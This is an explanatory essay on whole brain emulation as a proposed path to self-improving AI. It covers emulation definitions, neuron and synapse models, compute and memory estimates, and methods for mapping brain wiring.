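# Simulated brains as a route to self-improving artificial minds: emulation, compression, speed and selection

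## What the proposal is and what would have to work

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular brain, work out how its cells connect, and write software that behaves as that brain did. Neuroscientists have built rough models of this kind for a worm, a fish larva and a fruit fly, but nobody has yet built a fully accurate one for any animal.

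A more ambitious proposal is to use a copied brain as the starting point for artificial intelligence. Developers now build AI mostly by training large artificial neural networks on text and other data. Under this proposal, they would instead replace the copied brain with a model that does the same things with less computation, and run that model far faster than a living brain. They would then make many altered versions and keep the best. If one became good enough at research, it could take over designing its successors.

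Someone who wanted to carry this out would have to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a level of biological detail, anywhere from one simple unit per brain cell down to individual molecules.
2. Map a brain at that level.
3. Turn the map into a running model.
4. Test whether the model behaves like the animal.
5. Compress the model so that it costs less to run.
6. Run it faster than real time.
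7. Make variants and select among them.
8. Have the selected variants improve the models that follow them.

Research on brain emulation concentrates on the first half of this list. Compression, speed, selection and self-improvement are studied separately, mostly in machine learning, and few people have tried to combine the two areas of research.

### Origins and size of the field

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early popular account of the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain, layer by layer, with a running simulation. The first detailed technical plan came twenty years later in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It describes the scanning, modelling and computing that the project would need. Sandberg and Bostrom called the plan a first draft and said that much of it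 was speculative.

Their roadmap rests on the hypothesis that emulating a brain requires a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the brain as a whole. Why a piece of cortex is organised as it is might remain unknown even after a successful copy. Much of the idea's appeal comes from this hypothesis, because if it holds, engineers could obtain a working mind without a theory of intelligence. They would also lack a blueprint to edit, which is one reason the later steps rely on imitation and on trial and selection rather than on design.

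Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, made the first assessment on this scale since the roadmap. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even including the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. They add that such numbers are hard to determine, but either figure would be very small for a project of this size.

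### Neurons, synapses and the sizes of brains

Neurons are the brain cells that matter most for these models. A typical neuron receives signals from many others and, when their combined effect is strong enough, fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely or less likely to fire. Most neurons of the worm *C. elegans* seem to pass on smoothly varying signals instead of spikes.

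A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Researchers make one by chemically fixing a dead brain, slicing it and imaging the slices, so it records the wiring at a single moment. In a living brain, synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and some appear or vanish. This process, called plasticity, is the main basis of learning. Hormones and other chemicals, called neuromodulators, also change the behaviour of many neurons at once, and a wiring map shows little of their action.

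A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and computing needs are measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates that each modelled neuron needs one to ten million FLOP/s, though the figure depends heavily on how much detail the model includes.

Brain emulation research concentrates on five organisms.

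| Organism | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days old | about 100,000 | no figure yet | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | roughly 200 billion | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | roughly 250–500 trillion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

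Most of these figures come from the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, but the synapse totals for mouse and human are rough estimates. The mouse total is a density of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre multiplied by the volume of the whole brain, which assumes that every region is equally dense. The human total starts from Schons's Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, where he judges 600 synapses per neuron to be five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000.

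*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the increase in neurons at about 500-fold from worm to fly, another 500-fold from fly to mouse, and 1,200-fold from mouse to human. The number of synapses grows even faster because the number per neuron also rises, from about 20 in a worm to about 360 in a fly and about 3,000 in a mouse, according to the table. A model that stores a separate number for every synapse therefore grows much faster than the neuron count suggests.

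### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, at a stated level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and may imitate them convincingly. But if a friend asks it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas a working copy of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary cannot yield an emulation because it holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

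Sandberg and Bostrom had already given the distinction a mathematical form. Let the brain have a state x, which changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, while a rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each model state is paired with exactly one brain state. This second condition rules out a model whose outputs match the brain's only because of its output rule G.

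This definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A good emulation would then do something the original brain might have done, but would not have to reproduce every spike.

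Some writers use these terms more loosely. Schons told the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, in May 2026 that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, but in the Asimov Press essay he doesn't call them that because their architecture is so unlike a brain's. The two statements differ only in how they use the term. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drops the internal condition altogether. It counts as an emulation any program that behaves truly as a human over long periods, and it allows the program to modify itself.

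A builder who wants only a capable machine need not care whether it works like a brain inside, and language models show how far imitating outputs can go. But compressing a brain model, speeding it up and selecting among its variants take it outside the conditions in which it was tested. If the model gave the right outputs for the wrong reasons, those tests offer little assurance about how it will behave under the new conditions. An emulation offers more assurance but no guarantee, since a variant with altered wiring no longer follows the original rule f either.

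### The minimum for an emulation

To make the definition usable, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "minimal brain emulation". On the report's website they require that such a model

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- treat each neuron at least as a point neuron, a single unit with no spatial extent;
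- work on the timescale of spikes.

A model that passes is only a candidate. Its builders still have to measure separately how closely its predictions match the living animal.

The 2025 report counts a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90 percent of neurons at once, while the website requires 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The difference matters little at present because the closest recordings, in zebrafish larvae, reach about 80 percent and are too slow to resolve single spikes.

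The minimum leaves out plasticity and neuromodulation, and these omissions matter more for a self-improving mind. A frozen-weight model, whose synaptic strengths never change, could satisfy every item on the list. Such a copy of a human brain might keep what the person knew and hold a thought for a while in ongoing activity, but it would probably form no lasting memories, which is a severe handicap for a researcher. Schons's guide sets a stricter bar for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It requires the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells, a virtual body and multi-compartment neurons, which are modeled as several connected electrical segments so that a cell's branches can compute separately. No existing model meets this bar. Of these features, at least plasticity looks necessary for self-improvement.

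Researchers at the University of Warwick propose ranking models by the biological measurements behind them rather than by their components. On their "measurement-defined emulation scale", the attainable fidelity depends on how fine, complete and easily updated those measurements are. This emphasis is sensible because a programmer can quickly add a plasticity rule to a model, but without measurements the rule will be a guess.

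### Which steps could be skipped

Some of the eight steps have no substitute. Every model has some level of detail, even if its builders never argued for it, and none of the later steps can happen without a model that runs. Self-improvement, the last step, is the purpose of the proposal. A team could skip testing, but it would then not know what it had copied, and undetected errors would pass into every later version. The tests also have to cover more than a single good performance. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* calls for a simulated worm that responds to a poke or a flash of light as the real worm would, and that keeps behaving like a worm instead of accumulating errors.

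The wiring map is easier to do without. No complete map of a mouse brain exists, so modellers of mouse cortex already infer much of the wiring from statistics about cell types. A bolder shortcut would be to use no wiring data and train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity. With either method, the builder can no longer claim to have copied a particular brain, though that may not matter to them. Training on recorded activity also has a milder form of the problem with the diary. Recordings of neurons carry far more information than a diary, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, so quite different models can fit the same data. They recommend switching chosen neurons on or off and observing what follows.

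Compression and speed are optional in principle. A rich enough builder could buy more computers instead of shrinking the model, and many copies working in parallel can replace one fast copy if the work can be divided among them. Research can be only partly divided, because some steps depend on earlier results. In practice, simulating a human-sized brain would need compression or faster computation. The largest attempt so far, a much simplified model of 86 billion neurons built at Fudan University in China, ran 120 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors.

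Whether selection is necessary depends on whose brain the builders copy. A faithful copy of a scientist could do research on its first day, and selection among variants would be just one way to improve it. If the builders copied a fly, selection or some other form of training would have to supply everything that separates a fly from a scientist, and they would have to ask what the fly's brain had contributed that a randomly wired network would not. Scientists cited by the Allen Institute expect emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. A project that starts now must therefore either wait for human-scale mapping or rely on selection to produce most of the abilities it wants.

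## Choosing how much biological detail to simulate

The builders must choose a level of detail before they map a brain, because the level determines what the map must record. If they include too little, the model may not behave like the brain. Each addition requires more computation and usually measurements that nobody has made. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues describe the hardware needs of an emulation as "radically uncertain". Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of biological detail simulated.

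### From firing rates to molecules

The simplest useful model of a neuron is a firing-rate unit, which stores one number for how often the neuron is firing. The program computes that number from the rates of the input neurons, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, so an update takes about one multiplication and one addition per connection. Most artificial neural networks use units much like this. A rate model has no individual spikes, so it cannot represent whether two spikes arrived together or 20 milliseconds apart. It may be adequate for the worm, whose signals are mostly graded, but it does not meet the minimum for an emulation.

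The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds the spikes. It treats the cell membrane as a leaky store of electric charge. Incoming current raises the voltage, which otherwise drains back towards a resting value, and when the voltage reaches a threshold the neuron fires and the program resets it. The equation is

τ du/dt = (u_rest − u) + R·I

where u is the voltage, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ a time constant that sets how slowly the charge drains. A computer advances the equation in small steps of length Δt:

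u_new = u + (Δt/τ) · (u_rest − u + R·I)

Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Its voltage is now −60 millivolts, and the input R·I is 30 millivolts. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the change is (0.1/20) × (−70 + 60 + 30) = 0.1 millivolts. This brings the voltage to −59.9, which is below the threshold, so the neuron does not fire. If the input holds steady, the neuron fires at the 139th step, about 14 milliseconds after the start.

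If the program computes Δt/τ and R·I beforehand, each step takes four arithmetic operations per neuron. That is 4,000 FLOP/s per neuron with one-millisecond steps and 40,000 with 0.1-millisecond steps. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same range.

A model this simple has no ion channels and no shape, and it cannot fire in bursts. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for recovery after a spike and four adjustable parameters, and can reproduce bursting and many other firing patterns. It takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond with coarse time steps, but its behaviour changes with the step size, and accurate runs can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

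Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more physical model in 1952, based on recordings from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. It follows the currents that flow through separate kinds of channel in the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

Here V is the voltage, C the membrane's capacity to hold charge and I the current from outside. The other three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is the maximum conductance of that type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on the voltage. In this model the threshold and the shape of the spike result from the channels' behaviour, whereas in the integrate-and-fire model the programmer sets them. Simulating one neuron this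 way takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, or around a million FLOP/s.

All of these are point neurons. A real neuron receives most of its input on branches called dendrites, and the voltage can differ from one branch to the next. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into segments, gives each its own channels, and lets current flow between neighbours in proportion to their difference in voltage. It can then reproduce electrical events confined to a single branch, such as a response to simultaneous inputs there. Some models have thousands of compartments, though Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are often enough.

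Below this level, a model tracks molecules. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, cites a simulation of one dendritic spine, one of the tiny protrusions on which many synapses sit. The simulation tracked about 1,000 molecules for ten seconds of biological time and took roughly 2,400 processor-core-hours. At that rate, simulating the spine in real time would take more than 800,000 cores, even if the work divided perfectly among them. Molecular dynamics tracks individual atoms. Its runs usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds and at most a few microseconds, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues expect modellers to use molecular dynamics to work out the parameters of simpler models, but never to run a brain.

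### Synapses and the cost of a whole brain

Synapses greatly outnumber neurons, so the choice of synapse model can affect the total computation more than the choice of neuron model. In the synapse model that needs the least computation, each spike makes the current into the receiving neuron jump by a fixed amount. A slightly more realistic model makes the current rise and fade over a few milliseconds, following a curve called an alpha function. The Tsodyks-Markram model also gives the synapse a limited stock of resources, which each spike partly uses up and which recovers over time. A rapid series of spikes can therefore weaken the synapse for a while, or strengthen it if each spike enables the next to release more.

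Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing requirements of two combinations of neuron and synapse models. The lower bound uses integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses. The "moderately complex" case uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with Tsodyks-Markram synapses. Neither includes long-term plasticity, and even the second is far from full biological realism.

The 2026 essay takes its figures for the second case, 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse, from the report's data repository. The synapse figure amounts to about eight operations at each of 10,000 steps a second. The essay's author made the calculations with the help of an AI model and calls them rough, but the multiplication is easy to check. The table applies these figures, and those for the simpler neurons, to the cell counts given earlier. For human synapses it uses the repository's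 count of 170 trillion.

| Component | Cost per unit | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons | 40,000 FLOP/s | 6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons | about 1 million FLOP/s | 1 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Five-compartment neurons | 3.45 million FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Tsodyks-Markram synapses | 80,000 FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
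| Memory for those synapses | 16 bytes | 0.8 gigabytes | 3 terabytes | 2.7 petabytes |

Synapses account for 98 percent of the arithmetic in the human case. The total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s agrees with the roughly 10¹⁹ that Zanichelli and colleagues give on their website. The total would be 2 to 4 × 10¹⁹ with the 250 to 500 trillion synapses estimated earlier for a human brain.

Published estimates of the computation needed to simulate a mouse brain differ by a factor of 50 to 100. A caption in the 2025 report gives 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron and about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, while the website gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵. The caption's arithmetic probably leaves out the synapses, since its upper figure of 4 million is close to what a five-compartment neuron alone requires. Its memory figure of 1 to 2 terabytes does seem to include them, since at 16 bytes per synapse that is room for roughly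 60 to 125 billion synapses. Updating that many at 80,000 FLOP/s each would take 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same range as on the website. Scaling the caption's upper figure per neuron to a human brain therefore gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which omits nearly all the computation in a simulation that updates every synapse at every step.

Simulating more biological detail would steeply increase the computing power needed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of its electrophysiology, and 10²⁵ for one that includes its metabolism. With 86 billion neurons, these come to about 12 million, 120 billion and 120 trillion FLOP/s per neuron. The El Capitan supercomputer, at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, exceeds the first estimate, but reaching the second would take nearly 6,000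 such machines.

### Computing only when something happens

The totals in the table assume that the program updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second on average, so in almost all of these updates no spike has arrived. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. It can skip the other updates because the synapse's variables decay towards their resting values between spikes. If a variable was a distance d from rest at the last update, then after a time Δt the distance is d·e^(−Δt/τ), where τ is the decay time constant, so the program can calculate the current value in one step.

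*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* counts 90 to 100 operations for such a jump, most of them for computing three exponentials. At one spike a second, a synapse then needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses in a human brain need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations change continuously and allow no comparable shortcut, so the neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The whole simulation therefore needs 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 44 times less than before. The essay gives a range of 10 to 50 times less for a real machine, because firing rates are uncertain and spikes have to travel between processors.

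Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, expecting to cut compute by several orders of magnitude even when the neurons still run step by step. The per-unit compute figures in their own repository do not support this, because the neurons alone would limit the reduction to about 47-fold for a human brain and about ninefold for a fly, which has far fewer synapses per neuron. The event-driven total is about 4 million FLOP/s per neuron with synapses included, within Schons's range of one to ten million.

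Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, are designed to compute in this way. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or only about 110 synapses per neuron. That is enough neurons for sixteen mouse brains but, on the estimates above, enough synapses for two at most. Event-driven methods also lose some of their advantage in large, densely connected networks with many spikes, because tracking the events adds computation.

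### Why memory becomes the limit

Event-driven computation saves much arithmetic but no storage, since the machine has to hold the state of every synapse whether or not a spike arrives. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Long-term plasticity would roughly double that, to around 5 petabytes, because the machine must also store a record of each synapse's recent activity. El Capitan has just over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. One human brain model that could learn would nearly fill that memory, while its event-driven arithmetic would need less than a fifth of the machine's peak speed.

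Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a single chip, is also fast enough for the arithmetic that Zanichelli and colleagues assign to a mouse brain in their caption, but it has too little memory. It has 288 gigabytes, and simulating the brain takes 1 to 2 terabytes.

A second difficulty is moving the data. A program that reads 16 bytes for every human synapse 10,000 times a second must fetch about 27 exabytes per second. Event-driven updates cut this more than a thousandfold, to 10 or 15 petabytes per second, but they scatter the reads irregularly through memory, which hardware handles poorly. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons also identifies reading and writing data, rather than the speed of arithmetic, as the main computational bottleneck for brain models.

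Hardware trends have made the imbalance worse. Peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan is about 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only about 540 times as much memory.

Programmers can sometimes save memory by doing more computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, recounts how Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model described above, ran a brain simulation whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. This requires a rule that generates the wiring, so it would not work for a connectome copied from a particular animal or for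 synapses that have changed through learning.

### Why one estimate is 10¹⁹ and another 10¹⁵

Carlsmith wrote his study for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI systems might match human abilities. He concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. His central figure of 10¹⁵ is about 14,000 times lower than the total for five-compartment neurons with Tsodyks-Markram synapses.

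Most of the disagreement disappears once the two purposes are clear. The higher figure is the cost of running one particular biological model by the most straightforward method. Carlsmith was estimating a budget big enough for the brain's cognitive work, by whatever software. He considered four ways to do so:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance;
- scaling up from artificial systems that already do the job of some part of the brain, such as the retina or visual cortex;
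- using the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound;
- using the rate at which information moves around the brain.

He gave most weight to the first, which produced a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

But the first method also describes a kind of brain model, and Carlsmith's median for running one is again about 10¹⁵. So the two figures also reflect different views of how much biology matters. By a rough calculation, event-driven synapses would reduce 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10¹⁷. Replacing the five-compartment neurons with integrate-and-fire neurons would reduce it further to about 2 × 10¹⁶, most of which would be the 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. If ten operations were enough, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁵, well inside Carlsmith's range. The first change only removes wasted work, but the other two remove biological detail, and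 nobody knows whether a brain model could do without it.

Carlsmith's number is therefore more useful as an indication of how much computation a compressed model might save while still doing the brain's work, and cannot be used as an estimate of the computation an emulation would need. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that the way he found them may have favoured lower estimates, and that neuroscience has no consensus on the matter. His figures also assume adequate memory and bandwidth, which is a large assumption for brain models.

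### Which details matter

The dispute concerns dendrites, neuromodulators, glia and gap junctions. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, some of which influence synapses, and gap junctions are pores through which current passes directly from one neuron to another. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the importance of neuromodulators, glia and gap junctions as poorly understood. They also do not settle the question about dendrites, which is whether their branches need separate compartments.

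Some evidence favours simple models. The fruit fly model that a Berkeley group published in 2024 combined simple neurons with the measured wiring of the whole brain, and it predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* adds that patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that the brain's moment-to-moment workings tolerate a lot of error. Carlsmith argues that spikes, chemical synapses and learning account for nearly all of the brain's computation, and that its other signalling processes add little.

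None of this evidence is very strong. The fly model reproduced only a few responses, and most of the virtual brain was silent. Brain injury removes some cells but leaves the rest working normally, whereas a wrong equation would affect every neuron in the model. A drug is a closer comparison because it changes the same molecular process throughout the brain, and this evidence points the other way. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. SSRI antidepressants change how people process emotion. A single amino acid difference in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognition. The essay infers that a model with slightly wrong learning rules would probably remain coherent but drift away from the original person, much as someone changes under long-term medication.

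Laboratory recordings show that dendrites can produce local electrical events, which point neurons cannot reproduce. It is still unclear how much these events affect the behaviour of a whole network. One way to measure how complicated a single neuron's responses are is to train an artificial neural network to imitate them. The importance of gap junctions and glia is harder to judge. Gap junctions are often not visible in electron microscope images, so modellers who rely on these images tend to leave the junctions out without testing whether they matter.

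A slow process can take little computing power to simulate and still be essential, so Carlsmith's argument about computing requirements doesn't show that such processes can be left out. Hormones and many neuromodulators act over seconds or longer, so a program could update their effects rarely. By the 2026 essay's estimate, even the common learning rule that adjusts a synapse according to the order in which two neurons spike would add only about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a human brain. It is harder to find out what the chemicals do, in which cells, and how strongly. A shortage of computing power is therefore a poor reason to leave out neuromodulation or plasticity. A lack of data is a better reason, but leaving them out could still make the simulation less accurate.

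The right level of detail also depends on what the builders want the model to do. Schons's standard for a biologically faithful emulation seems higher than necessary for a model that only has to react for a few seconds. Leaving out the chemistry of learning is much riskier in a model meant to learn and do research.

### An experiment in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle the dispute, and they propose a "detail-first" strategy in worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. Researchers would record and manipulate an animal's neural activity, then map that same animal's neural wiring and molecules. Such combined datasets are exceptionally rare.

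With data of this kind, modellers could build the most detailed model that the measurements support and remove one feature at a time. They would fit each version to part of the recordings and test it on the rest, especially on responses to stimulation not used in the fitting. If the model's errors stayed smaller than the differences between repeated trials in the living animal after they removed the gap junctions, they could leave gap junctions out, at least for the behaviour they tested. If merging the dendrites into a single point made the predictions clearly worse, they would have to keep the compartments. Computing power would not be an obstacle, because simulating a fly brain with five-compartment neurons takes only about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which a single graphics processor can supply.

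Recording brain activity is the harder part. Calcium imaging, the usual method for recording a whole small brain, infers activity from light-emitting sensors and typically takes 1 to 30 readings a second. That is too slow to detect most individual spikes, so calcium imaging could not reliably distinguish a good spiking model from a good rate model. Voltage imaging is fast enough and has recently approached tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae, but only in short recordings. Calcium recordings run longer, from minutes to hours, but long-term learning can take days.

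A result from a small brain may not carry over to a large one. Mammalian neurons are bigger than a fly's and branch in more complex ways, so a finding that flies can be modelled without dendrites would be weak evidence about mice or people. Until researchers have tested mammals too, it is safer to record more detail than the first models will use. Modellers can simplify the data later, but mapping destroys the brain, so they can't go back to look for a molecule that the first scan missed.

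## Mapping the wiring of a brain

Once the builders have chosen a level of detail, they need a wiring map, or connectome, that supports it. Even a complete connectome leaves out much of what a working model needs, including the strengths of most synapses. Anyone can already download a complete map of a fly's brain, but a map of a mouse brain would cost between $100 million and more than $20 billion, depending mostly on how much of the tracing software's work people still have to check.

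### From tissue to wiring diagram

Researchers first fix the brain by soaking it in chemicals that lock its cells in place. For electron microscopy, they also stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. At a slice thickness of 30 nanometres, one millimetre of tissue makes about 33,000 slices. The microscope photographs each slice, and software aligns the photographs into a three-dimensional image. The image's smallest elements, called voxels, are typically about 10 nanometres on a side.

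Other software then traces each neuron through the image. As Januszewski and Jain explain in *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Google's flood-filling networks start at a single point and find all the other points in the same cell. Another common method estimates how likely each pair of neighbouring voxels is to lie in the same neuron, then uses these estimates to group the voxels. Other programs look for synapses. Finally, human proofreaders check the traced neurons and correct mistakes.

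Cutting tissue into blocks can also leave gaps in the image. The team that mapped the male fruit fly found small gaps between its blocks after fitting them back together on the computer. Michał Januszewski of Google says in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that a generative model redraws the image as if the gaps were not there, so that the tracing software can ignore them. The redrawn parts are guesses, which matters little when the gaps are narrow but more as they widen.

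Gaps are a bigger obstacle in mammals, whose neurons run much further. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) point out in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that nobody has traced neurons through even a cube of sliced tissue one millimetre on each side. Mapping a mouse brain would require about 500 such cubes.

### Split and merged neurons

Tracing software makes two main kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge joins parts of different neurons into one.

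If a split cuts off a neuron's output fibre near the cell body, the modelled neuron still receives signals but affects nothing, and the synapses on the loose fibre belong to no known cell. A merge adds connections that never existed. If neurons A and B become one cell, A's inputs also drive B's outputs and B's inputs also drive A's, so half of the routes through the merged cell are false. If A excites other neurons and B inhibits them, a modeller who gives the merged cell a single sign will also reverse the effect of one neuron's outputs.

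Tracing errors affect long fibres most. If errors fall at random, on average once every L millimetres, the probability that the software traces a fibre of length d without error is e^(−d/L). For a 10-millimetre fibre, that probability is about 1 in 22,000 with one error per millimetre and 29 percent with one error every 8 millimetres.

According to the Asimov Press essay, proofreading, or correcting the tracing, takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Payne and colleagues cite a project that comprehensively traced about 1,500 mouse neurons and needed over a million manual fixes, roughly 700 per neuron.

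### Electron microscopes or expanded tissue

Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for tracing densely packed fibres. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by embedding the tissue in a gel and making the gel swell. If the tissue grows k-fold in each direction, the effective resolution is about 200/k nanometres, or 40 nanometres at fivefold expansion and 10 at twentyfold.

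However, expanding tissue by a factor of k in each dimension multiplies the volume that microscopes must scan by k³. At twentyfold expansion, a mouse brain becomes about 3.5 litres of gel and a human brain 8 to 12 cubic metres.

In 2025 Google and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria published LICONN, the first light-microscopy method for mapping all the neurons and connections in a block of tissue. *A new light on neural connections* (Januszewski and Jain, 2025) reports that LICONN works as well as electron microscopy. The table compares the two approaches and includes PRISM, an expansion method from the nonprofit E11 Bio.

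| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Fineness | about 10 nm | about 20 × 20 × 50 nm (LICONN); 35 × 35 × 80 nm (PRISM) |
| Tissue per microscope per year | about 4.4 mm³ | about 1.3 mm³ (LICONN) |
| Images of a mouse brain | about 500 petabytes | about 100 petabytes (PRISM) |
| Molecules | very few directly | 23 proteins in the PRISM pilot |

The electron microscopy speed comes from a plan to image a mouse brain with 20 microscopes in five years. The LICONN speed comes from a test that imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. Faster light microscopes do not yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron. The PRISM data volume assumes one byte per voxel for each of the 23 proteins.

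Expansion has a clearer advantage in revealing the brain's chemistry. Electron microscope images show a synapse's shape but not which receptors it contains. Software can infer some chemical information from them indirectly. The FlyWire consortium, which mapped a female fly's brain, assigned a main neurotransmitter to most of its neurons this way. In expanded tissue, researchers can apply glowing antibodies that stick to chosen proteins, then wash them off and apply others. This is a strong reason to prefer expansion if it proves reliable at scale.

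### Barcodes and automated proofreading

E11 Bio's method makes neurons easier to tell apart before software traces them. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 proteins. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, so the neuron fills with its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. After expanding the tissue fivefold, they stain and image it seven times to see which proteins each cell contains. If two broken pieces of fibre carry the same barcode and lie close together, the software can join them, even across a gap.

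Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, combinations, but each protein appeared in only about 20 percent of cells. If the proteins appear independently, two neurons agree on any one of them with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all 18 with probability 0.68¹⁸, or about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 262,144 if each protein appeared in half the cells. In the pilot, 80 percent of cells had a unique barcode, but the sample was only 0.01 cubic millimetres, about 1/44,000 of a mouse brain. A whole brain would contain far more repeats, so the software would still need position and shape to decide which pieces belong together.

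Payne and colleagues found that barcodes let the software trace neurons eight times further before making an error than a single colour did. They counted only neurons that the viruses had labelled, but a complete map must also include the unlabelled ones.

Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, instead improves the tracing of neurons in grey images. It proposes ways to join fragments and scores how closely each resulting shape resembles a real neuron, which it learned from thousands of human-checked examples. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold.

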